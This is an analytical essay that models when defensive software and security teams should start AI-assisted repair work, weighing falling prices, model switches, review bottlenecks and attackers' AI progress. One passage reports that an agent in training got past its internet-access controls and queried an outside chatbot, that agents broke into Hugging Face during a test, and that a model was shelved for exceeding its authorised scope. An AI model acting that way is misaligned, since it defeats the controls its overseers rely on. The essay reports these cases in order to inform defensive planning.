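A team that could finish quickly might still wait because the AI is expensive. Let B be the bill for the AI's work at today's prices, c the cost of a month's delay, and t_p the time in which prices fall by a factor of e. The cost of waiting s months is then

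c × s + B × e^(−s/t_p)

and setting the slope to zero gives

s* = t_p × ln(B / (c × t_p))

Waiting for lower prices is worthwhile only if the work would cost more today than t_p months of delay. With prices falling five- to tenfold a year, t_p is between 5.2 and 7.5 months. If going without the protection causes $200,000 of damage a month, the minimum bill that justifies waiting is $1.0 million to $1.5 million, depending on how fast prices fall. For a $3 million bill, the best wait is between five and six months.

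Few teams can be that sure of the price trend. Zhu found in August 2026 that the price per completed task can trend up or down depending on the time window chosen. Newer models often work longer on each task, which is one reason a finished job can cost more even as the cost of a fixed benchmark result falls.

Total spending is also going up, evidently because researchers ask for more results when each one is cheaper. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that the average OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

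A small pilot is a better guide than a published trend to how fast a team's own repairs are getting cheaper. The team can run the same 50 repairs on last year's model and this year's, then compare the cost per repair that a reviewer accepts. That cost should include the reviewer's time, which may not fall at all.

### Pauses and restricted features

The risk of a delayed or restricted release became real at OpenAI in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same title, stated that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems, and that the pace must depend on keeping human control. OpenAI had already used that power in August, and used it again within weeks of the post.

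In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

In September an agent that OpenAI was training got past the controls on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Soon afterwards it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model had not reliably stayed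 within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, as Infobae reported, so a team that had planned around the October release waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new model. That delay is small for a two-year project, but it can still change the best decision for a team partway through its wait.

Suppose all progress stops while the example team is waiting, then later resumes at the old rate without making up the lost time. The team can start immediately with the models it has, or wait until the pause ends and start at the best date after that.

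| Months already waited when progress stops | Length of the work if it starts then (months) | Longest pause worth sitting out (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 8.8 | 8.7 | 0 |

Early in its wait, the team can wait through a pause of several months. Six months in, it should start at once unless it expects the pause to end within about two weeks. The table overstates the risk from one company's pause, because other companies keep releasing models and the delayed release may bring a bigger jump. An industry-wide slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for in September, would be closer to the table's assumption.

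METR saw no sign of a major technical obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding. Even if the finding is right, better models may not reach outsiders quickly. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October and were still unreleased in early November.

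Software defenders may also have limited access to the best AI tools, because the skills that help them find flaws also help attackers. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI says it plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak, but a team outside the programme can't count on getting the performance shown in published tests.

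If a team knows when it will get access to a model that doubles its speed, the model is worth waiting for if it arrives within half the time the project would take at the current speed. For a six-month repair campaign, that means within three months. Better models don't shorten the application process for access, so the team should apply now even if it intends to start the project later.

### If every defender waits

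Progress could also stall because defenders are waiting for it. Heller's trend line for starships relied on somebody continuing to build faster vehicles, which nobody would do if every crew waited at home. Whether defenders face the same problem depends on who produces the improvement.

Most of the improvement in AI will probably arrive whatever defensive teams do, since defensive projects are a small part of the market for general AI models. AI companies also improve their models by using them. METR estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from using AI in its own development, though the figure is very uncertain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Under either explanation, a hospital's security team doesn't slow Anthropic's progress by waiting a year.

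Other improvements come only from doing defensive work. Somebody has to find out which kinds of flaws a model misses, collect its false alarms, build tests that tell good fixes from ones that only look good, and learn what makes maintainers accept an AI-written fix.

The tools around a model matter too. When METR moved the same tasks from one testing system to another, the measured horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 for GPT-4o and from 94 to 78 for o3. With a doubling time of four months, those drops equal about two and a half months of progress for GPT-4o and one month for o3. A team that has found a good set-up for its own work starts with an advantage of that size.

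Defenders can help improve the models by turning their problems into tasks that a computer can score, which AI companies can then use for training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is much harder to use where success is ill-defined, so AI may improve more slowly in fields without automatic checks. If defenders all wait for better models before writing these tasks, AI companies won't have them to train on.

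In the example project, suppose that part of the monthly improvement comes from defenders' own work and disappears if all of them wait.

| Share of the improvement that comes from defenders' work | Doubling time if everyone waits (months) | Best wait (months) | Finished, counted from today (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| A quarter | 8 | 8.4 | 20.0 |
| Half | 12 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
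| Three quarters | 24 | 0 | 24.0 |

A single team that waits still gets the six-month doubling time, because the others are working. If every team waits, improvement slows for all of them. If half of the improvement depends on the teams' work, waiting saves one month instead of six and a half. Nobody has measured this share for any kind of defensive work. It is probably small for finding and fixing ordinary flaws, which resembles the coding that AI companies already train for, and larger for detecting attacks on unusual equipment.

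Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, asked how the prospect of better technology should affect the timing of cuts in carbon emissions. If the technology improves through research, some of the cuts should be postponed until they are cheaper, but the research should not be.

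If the technology improves through use, early emissions cuts have an extra benefit, because people learn from them how to make later cuts more cheaply. But later cuts are still cheaper, which is a reason to wait. Goulder and Mathai show that theory alone can't settle which effect is stronger.

General AI models resemble the research case, except that somebody else pays for the research. Learning how to apply them to a particular defence resembles the case of learning through use, and whether it favours starting early or waiting depends on how much a month of early work teaches. Goulder and Mathai's planner decides for everyone and so counts all of the learning. A single team counts only the learning it will use itself, so it will tend to start later than would be best for defenders as a group. A funder that supports many teams can correct for this by paying a few to start early and publish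 their tests, their failures and the cost of each accepted repair.

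## Changing models midway, and steps that AI does not speed up

Switching to better models midway removes most of the reason to wait, because a team that starts early doesn't have to finish with the model it began with. The remaining reason to wait is weaker when part of the project takes just as long with any model.

### Starting now and upgrading on the way

Suppose that changing models costs nothing and that the team always uses the best AI available. After t months that AI is e^(t/t_c) times as fast as today's, so the team gets through work at that multiple of today's pace. Adding up the work from the start to a finishing time T gives

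work done by T = t_c × (e^(T/t_c) − 1)

The project ends when this equals the current duration N, so

T = t_c × ln(1 + N/t_c)

For the example project, N/t_c is 2.77 and T is 11.5 months. Waiting for the best start date and then keeping one model takes 17.5 months.

Starting now and upgrading midway always finishes sooner than waiting. On the day the waiting team starts, the upgrading team has the same AI and less work left, and its AI keeps getting faster after that. The best wait gives a finish time of t_c × ln(2.718 × N/t_c), while upgrading gives t_c × ln(1 + N/t_c), which is earlier for any project long enough to be worth delaying. The gap between the two dates grows with the size of the project but never exceeds one critical time, which is 8.7 months here. Upgrading also speeds up projects too short to be worth delaying, cutting a six-month job to 4.6 months.

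The incentive trap also disappears. Nobody can overtake a team that always has the newest tools and a head start.

| Plan for the example project | Start (month) | Months of work | Finish (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, keep today's AI | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Wait, then keep one model | 8.8 | 8.7 | 17.5 |
| Start now, upgrade midway | 0 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Wait, then upgrade midway | 8.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |

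A team that starts now and upgrades along the way doesn't need to forecast the rate of progress. If the doubling time turned out to be 12 months instead of six, the team that waited 8.8 months would finish in month 23.2, and the team that started at once would finish in month 15.1. If progress stopped on the first day, the team that started at once would finish in month 24, and the team that waited would finish in month 32.8.

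But it takes 11.5 months of work, nearly three more than waiting does. A team that counts its own effort may still prefer to start later and upgrade from there, as in the last row, which beats the ordinary wait on both the finishing date and the amount of work. At the beginning, each month of delay pushes the finish back by only about eight days, because the team does so little in its first month compared with its last. With c for the cost of a month of delay and w for the cost of a month of work, the best wait is now

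s* = t_c × ln((w/c) × N/t_c)

The example team should therefore start at once unless a month of work costs more than 36% as much as a month of delay. If the two cost the same, it should wait 8.8 months and then work for six.

### What a change of model costs

AI speeds up in jumps, with each new model, and switching models takes time. Suppose a model twice as fast as the last one comes out every six months, and each switch pauses the example project for a while. A team that waits until month 6 or month 12 to start, and then keeps the model released that month, finishes in month 18 in both cases.

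| Time lost at each change (months) | Finish if the team changes in months 6 and 12 | Finish if it changes once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 19 |

Starting early has no advantage over waiting if switching to the new model takes three months. By month 6 the team has done six months of work, which the new model could redo in three, so the early work saves only the three months that the switch takes up. In a project of any size, early work saves no time if moving it to the new model would take at least as long as having the new model redo it.

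Teams that sell products built on language models change models often. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how this went for Tursio, a search product that turns ordinary questions into database queries. Each question triggers an average of 33 calls to a language model. When the company ran its old prompts (the written instructions to the model) on two newer OpenAI models, 98% and 97.3% of its tests passed. In one of the small but awkward failures, a model did not sort results by date when a user asked how something had changed over time. After the team rewrote its prompts with more explicit instructions, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The company then built another set of 110 questions to use at the next change.

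Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, report a similar experience at Verint, whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has had to replace models roughly every 12 months. Most of the labour went into checking. Three people graded 146 sampled answers by hand to test how far the team could trust its automatic grader, which the team then used to compare candidate models. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. The hand grading needs doing only once for each set of test questions, so later changes should take less work than the first.

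A defensive team can write such tests before it chooses a model, and a repair team can reuse the sample repairs from its pilot.

The size of the change depends on how the team has used the model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved software off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had withdrawn. Kim matched 5,139 changes to an official withdrawal, but two people who checked a sample judged only 62% of the sample to be genuine moves.

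| How the software used the model | Median lines of code added |
|---|---|
| Prompts only | 6 |
| Agents that use tools | 63 |
| Retrieval from a store of documents | 155 |
| A model fine-tuned on the developer's own data | 693 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of time, because testing can take far longer than editing, and fewer than 5% of the developers mentioned any evaluation. Still, a repair team that works through prompts and tools should expect a model change to take days or weeks, well short of three months. A team with a fine-tuned detector would lose more, because it can't carry the tuning over to a new base model. It could collect its examples early, since any model can learn from them, and tune late in the project.

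Kim's study also undermines the plan in the table's first row, which is to keep today's AI for 24 months. When a provider withdraws a commercial model, every request to it fails. Industry trackers that Kim cites say models now last six to 12 months, compared with 18 to 24 months before. Anthropic shut down Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, so a project that began on it in March 2025 would have lost it in under a year. A team can keep an open-weight model running on its own machines for as long as it likes. Other teams will have to change models during a long project and should budget for it.

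Some applications failed silently after a model was withdrawn. One, which identified dog breeds, caught the error and answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A security monitor that handled the error the same way could report no suspicious activity for weeks.

### When only part of the project speeds up

Let a be the share of the project that AI speeds up. The rest, (1 − a) × N, consists of fixed steps. If everything happens in sequence and the team keeps one model,

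finishing time = s + (1 − a) × N + a × N × e^(−s/t_c)

The fixed part doesn't depend on s, so it drops out of the slope and the best wait is

s* = t_c × ln(a × N/t_c)

This is the original formula for a project of length aN. If AI does not speed up a quarter of the example project, the best wait falls from 8.8 months to 6.3, and waiting saves three months instead of 6.5. If AI does not speed up half of it, the best wait is 2.8 months and saves half a month. If the part that speeds up would take less than 8.7 months with today's AI, waiting saves no time.

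The order of the steps matters much more than the wait. In the next table, the example project has 12 months of fixed steps and 12 months of work that AI speeds up.

| Arrangement | Finish (month) |
|---|---|
| In sequence, starting now with today's AI | 24 |
| In sequence, after the best wait | 23.5 |
| AI work first, upgrading midway, then the fixed steps | 19.5 |
| Fixed steps first, then AI work, upgrading midway | 14.6 |
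| Fixed steps and AI work side by side | 12 |

In the last row, the fixed steps set the finishing date, so the team has to start them today. If the team can't upgrade, it can start the AI work at any time in the first six months and still finish in month 12. If it can upgrade, it can start the AI work as late as month 8.3 and do 3.7 months of work.

Some fixed steps can't go first, such as a maintainer's approval of a repair, which has to wait until the repair exists. But a team can find out in advance who has to approve its repairs, get access to test machines, recruit reviewers and book the hours when a hospital will allow its systems to go down. It can also send repairs for approval in batches instead of saving them all for the end.

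### Faster coding and slower releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much of a software project AI speeds up. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that work on tasks alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all of them.

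| What Demirer and colleagues counted | After adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A planner who picks a doubling time from the top of this table will get the starting date badly wrong. The first of these tools came out in June 2022, and the paper is from May 2026. If the gains had built up evenly over those four years, lines of code would have doubled about once a year and releases about once every ten and a half years. The critical time would be 17 months based on lines of code and 15 years based on releases. The conversion is crude, since agents arrived only in 2025 and the number of releases doesn't measure how long a project takes. But it suggests that many projects that look worth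 delaying based on coding speed should start now.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. A value above 1 would mean that plenty of code could largely make up for a shortage of reviewers. A value of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 0.25, even unlimited output at one stage raises output at the next by a factor of only

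(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when it receives 1% more to work with. If θ were 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, unlimited free code would raise the next stage's output by 26%.

The formula treats the human effort at later stages as constant. In practice, developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, so the real ceiling is probably higher.

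The researchers also found that new apps had become more common in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them. This matters more for a defensive project than for an app marketplace, because a repair protects people only if it is installed.

### The queue for review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a review bottleneck at one company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

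Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that those written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Before the surge, nine out of ten changes that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved work. This time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

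Review takes days rather than months, so it hardly affects the timing of a single repair, but it matters a great deal to a campaign of many repairs. Suppose a team produces 1,000 repairs that each need an hour of review, and its two reviewers can each spare 20 hours a week. The review takes 25 weeks, whether the AI took a week or a year to write the repairs. Adding two more reviewers would halve that time, but a better model would shorten it only if its repairs were easier to check.

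The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories (stores of code) created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, a rise too small for the researchers to distinguish from no effect. Older repositories also used older programming languages and frameworks, so age may not be the cause. But defensive teams often work on old code, so a doubling time measured on new code may make their prospects look better than they are.

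Review doesn't always slow down AI-written code, because often nobody reviews it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects had received no review or comment from anyone else. They also closed faster than other pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations and found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, though weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. The review rate fell below 30% for what the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once.

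### If AI does the reviewing as well

Skipping review of a security repair would be reckless, but having AI do the review may not be. The company that He and colleagues studied used AI review on a large scale. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

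Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If AI can speed up review as it has sped up writing, much of the work that seems to take a fixed time today will get faster too, and *a* will move back towards 1.

The evidence is weaker for security repairs than for ordinary code, because a change is reversed only when somebody notices that something has broken, and a repair that leaves a flaw partly open may break nothing until an attacker finds it. He et al. also warn that their measures miss defects, outages and the long-term condition of the code. The automated reviews did not clear the queue for careful human review, which stayed slower than before, but the company sent fewer changes through it. A defensive team could likewise use automated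 review for repairs that a program can confirm by trying to trigger the flaw again, and keep its human reviewers for changes to things like passwords and encryption, where passing a test proves less.

A team may also be able to turn fixed steps into steps that AI speeds up. A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* lists problems worth working on before AI takes over most research. Some of them are hard to speed up with AI now, but a few years of hard work could make them easy to speed up. For a repair team, the equivalent might be writing thorough tests for a program that has none, so that an AI can check its own fixes.

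Suppose such work made six of the 12 fixed months in the last example as easy to speed up as the rest. If all the steps ran in sequence, the project would end about two and a half months earlier, whether the team waited and kept one model or did the fixed steps first and upgraded. It would therefore be worth spending up to that long on the tests. If the fixed steps ran alongside the AI work from the start and the team upgraded midway, the project would end in month 9.7 instead of month 12. This gain of 2.3 months is slightly smaller because the 18 months of AI work would then determine when the project ended.

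### Getting people to install it

After the last reviewer approves a repair, someone still has to install it, usually a person who works for a different organization. None of these studies of coding and review followed a repair as far as installation. The closest comparison is how developers behaved when a provider withdrew a model they relied on. In that case the deadline was public, and missing it could break the software.

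Even then, Kim estimates that 82% of the genuine moves came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the late changes, only 27% came within a month of the shutdown and 55% within three months. Some of the software changed late was probably not in use, since fewer than half of the late changes that Kim's two checkers judged genuine were emergency repairs. But a program with an unrepaired flaw keeps working, so its operator has even less to prompt them to update quickly.

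If installation takes three months, it adds three months to every plan in this section's tables where it has to come last. No model release will shorten it, but more notice might. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of the moves came late, compared with 13% after OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close one of its services. Leaving that service required developers to rewrite code rather than just change a model's name, which may have made them plan ahead, so the longer notice probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

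It seems the date must also be firm. Google published an earliest possible shutdown date for one of its models and later moved the actual date from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Developers switched away from the model at a steady rate of 23 to 29 changes a week from February to July, with no rush before either date. A repair team can agree on an installation date with the operators months ahead, before it has written the update and without describing the flaw.

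## Attackers who also improve, deadlines and partial protection

According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google has found attackers handing whole stages of live intrusions to AI agents. The astronomers' formula assumes that nobody opposes the project and that an unfinished project is worth nothing. Neither is true of most defensive projects, and dropping either assumption usually makes the best start date earlier.

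### When the work grows during the wait

A repair team has to fix the flaws that attackers are able to find. A flaw too obscure for today's attackers does no harm yet, but better AI brings more of these flaws within reach, so the list of necessary repairs grows. Suppose the work needed doubles every k months while the AI doing it doubles in speed every h months. If the size of the job is settled on the day the team starts, then

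finishing time = s + N × 2^(s/k − s/h)

This is the original formula with a longer doubling time, h × k/(k − h). Waiting can help only if k is greater than h, because otherwise the job grows at least as fast as the AI speeds up. For the example project, with h at six months, the results are:

| Time in which the work needed doubles (months) | Best wait (months) | Finished, counted from today (months) | Months saved by waiting |
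|---|---|---|---|
| The work doesn't grow | 8.8 | 17.5 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.4 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

The example project gains from waiting only if k is more than about 9.4 months, so a k slightly above h isn't enough. Below 9.4 months, the project's 24 months of work are shorter than the new critical time. If k is less than six months, waiting makes the work take longer. With k at 4.7 months, a six-month wait turns 24 months of work into 29, and the project finishes in month 35.

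The work may also keep growing after the team has started. If it does, and k is 12 months, a team that starts now and keeps today's AI never catches up. A team that waits and then uses one model throughout has to wait 26 months and finishes in month 35. A team that starts now and upgrades midway finishes in month 19.6.

How fast the work grows depends on the kind of defence. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla had earlier changed the design of its Firefox browser to block a series of similar flaws, instead of fixing them one by one. When its engineers later used AI models to look for weaknesses, the models tried the same line of attack many times, and the new design stopped these attempts. The work needed for defences of this kind, which include rewriting code in Rust, grows slowly if at all as attackers improve. The work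 needed to maintain a detector trained to recognise last year's attacks grows much faster.

### How fast attackers' AI is improving

In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks, measured at 80% success, was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two models released in the spring, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

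Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar result using its own 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024.

Both series have weak points. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure the best models well. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, so its results understate what an attacker with a larger allowance could do. When Lyptus gave one model five times its usual allowance, the horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The results may also overstate what attackers could do, because the tasks are self-contained exercises in which nobody defends the target.

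These are time horizons, so they can't be used as k in the formula. A rarer measurement compares the speed of two models on the same job. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, released 11 weeks later, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The later model was nearly three times as fast, but the comparison covers only one job and two models from one company.

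The test conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

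Nobody has directly measured how much extra work this progress creates for defenders, but Microsoft's monthly security updates give a rough idea. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) puts the November 2026 release at nearly 1,100 fixes, up from an average of around 100 a month in 2025. If the work grew in proportion to the number of fixes, it would be doubling about every five months, and a team whose AI doubles in speed every six months should never wait.

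That figure is probably too pessimistic. Many of the fixes exist because AI helped people look for flaws that attackers might never have found. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. The list misses attacks that nobody has noticed, and defenders can't know in advance which flaws will be exploited. Even so, the urgent work is clearly much smaller than the total.

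A team can estimate k for its own code by running last year's and this year's freely available models on the same sample and counting the real flaws each finds. If this year's model finds twice as many, k is about 12 months.

### The months before open models catch up

The strongest models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer, which can monitor users and block misuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it to remove the safeguards. Open-weight models have been weaker at hacking, so defenders with access to the best closed models get some time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. AISI calls this preparation time.

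In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. On simulated attacks with many steps, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Barry later estimated, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that GLM-5.2's successor was six to seven months behind.

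The gap is shorter than the critical time of 8.7 months. As with the training runs, a team gets the most done by a fixed date if it starts one critical time before it, so a team with less time than that should start today. If AI doubled in speed every four months, the critical time would be 5.8 months. A team with the full seven months could then wait five weeks, but waiting would get only 2% more done.

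In a gap of four to seven months, a team that keeps one model can finish a project that would take up to that long with today's model. If the team upgrades midway, it can finish one that would take up to five to 11 months with today's model. The example project is too big for the gap under any plan, so the team should divide it up and start with the flaws a model is most likely to find.

AISI warns that the past gap doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jumps of spring 2026. The next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, was still far behind the best American models on a test of hacking skills, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the past gap held for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, an open-weight model that could break into Zero Energy would arrive between January and April 2027. Haigh expects open-weight models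 to have that ability sometime in 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Only defenders who can use the best closed models have this head start, and many defenders can't get those models' full hacking abilities. The head start also gives no protection against attackers who get around a closed model's safeguards.

### Finishing before a fixed date

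Sometimes protection has to be ready by a particular date. If the example project has to be finished by month 12, waiting can't help, because a team that keeps one model can't finish before month 17.5. A team that starts now and upgrades midway finishes in month 11.5, with two weeks to spare, but only if AI improves smoothly. If new models instead come out every six months, each twice as fast as the last, the upgrading team has done three quarters of the work by month 12, compared with about half for any team that keeps one model. The upgrading team should therefore do the most important repairs first.

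With a deadline at month 18, the team that waits 8.8 months also succeeds, again with two weeks to spare. But if AI doubles in speed every nine months instead of six, that team finishes in month 21. It misses the deadline if the doubling time is longer than about 6.4 months. The team that started at once and upgraded would still be on time with a doubling time of 22 months.

Without a deadline, an error in the doubling time shifts the finish by a few weeks or months, and the gain if progress is faster than expected is about as large as the loss if it is slower. With a deadline, finishing four months early is worth little more than finishing a day early, but finishing a day late can make the work worthless. The team should therefore plan for slower progress than it expects, even if that means working longer than it probably needs to.

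The team that doesn't need its project until month 24 could start as late as month 22. Starting in month 18 would mean three months of work instead of 1.9, but the team would still finish on time if the doubling time turned out to be nine months instead of six. If missing the deadline would be as bad as losing 100 months of the team's work, the earlier start is worthwhile once the chance of such slow progress exceeds about 1%.

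Attackers' own progress may also set the deadline, in which case faster progress is dangerous because it brings the deadline closer. For example, if the protection has to be in place before AI becomes eight times as fast as it is today, the deadline is three doublings away.

| Doubling time (months) | Month in which AI is eight times as fast | Finish after waiting 8.8 months and keeping one model | Finish after starting now and upgrading midway |
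|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| 9 | 27 | 21.0 | 13.6 |

The waiting team is late in the first row, even though its own work also speeds up. With a fixed deadline in month 18, it would be late in the last row instead. The upgrading team meets both kinds of deadline in every row, so it doesn't need to know which kind it faces or how fast AI will improve.

AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive said, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If specialists in measuring these models can be that wrong over less than a year, a software team should allow for threats to arrive well before it forecasts.

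### Protection that builds up as the work proceeds

One way to give a half-finished repair campaign credit for the harm it already prevents is to count unprotected months, where a month with no protection counts as one and a month with half of the protection in place counts as half. If protection grows steadily from the start of the work to the end, the work period counts for half its length:

unprotected months = s + ½ × N × e^(−s/t_c)

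This is the original formula for a project half as long, so the best wait is

s* = t_c × ln(N/(2 × t_c))

Waiting is now worthwhile only for projects longer than two critical times, which is 17.3 months with a six-month doubling time. The example project takes 24 months, so it is just over the threshold.

| Plan for the example project | Unprotected months |
|---|---|
| Start now, keep today's AI | 12.0 |
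| Wait 2.8 months, then keep one model | 11.5 |
| Wait 8.8 months (the earliest finish), then keep one model | 13.2 |
| Start now, upgrade midway | 7.0 |

The wait that gets the project finished soonest is worse than not waiting, because it leaves everything open to attack for almost nine months. Even the best wait saves only half a month, and one bad week of switching models could cancel that saving.

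Protection rarely grows at a constant rate. If the team fixes the most dangerous flaws first, so that on average only a quarter of the danger remains while it works, starting now leaves 6.0 unprotected months, compared with 7.2 for the best wait in the table. Waiting would then help only if the project took longer than four critical times, or nearly three years. But if attackers can use any remaining gap equally well, a partial defence gives almost no protection and the original formula applies again.

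Software usually lies between these extremes. Mozilla points out that an attacker generally has to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection. But one usable flaw in each layer is enough, so the last few repairs are valuable.

Fixing flaws early is useful mainly if attackers would otherwise find the same ones, and the evidence so far suggests that separate searches sometimes do find the same flaws. Hackaday quotes the team behind OpenSSH, software for logging in to servers remotely, as saying it has seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and another researcher later found the same one independently. A defender who fixes what today's models can find is therefore likely to remove some of the flaws that attackers with similar models would find.

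The repair protects no one until it is installed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model exploited Firefox flaws whose fixes hadn't yet reached users. Each day of delay in installation adds a day to every plan in the table.

### Whether later models find what earlier ones missed

The best argument for waiting is that today's model might miss flaws that next year's would find. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in a contest where the organisers had planted the flaws and so knew how many there were. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*, the teams' AI systems found 37% of them in the 2024 semifinal and 77%, or 54 of 70, in the 2025 final. They repaired 43 of the 54. Better models don't account for all of the improvement, because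 the teams also had a year to work on their systems and the final used different challenges.

In the security company XBOW's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. With access to the source code, it missed 55% fewer.

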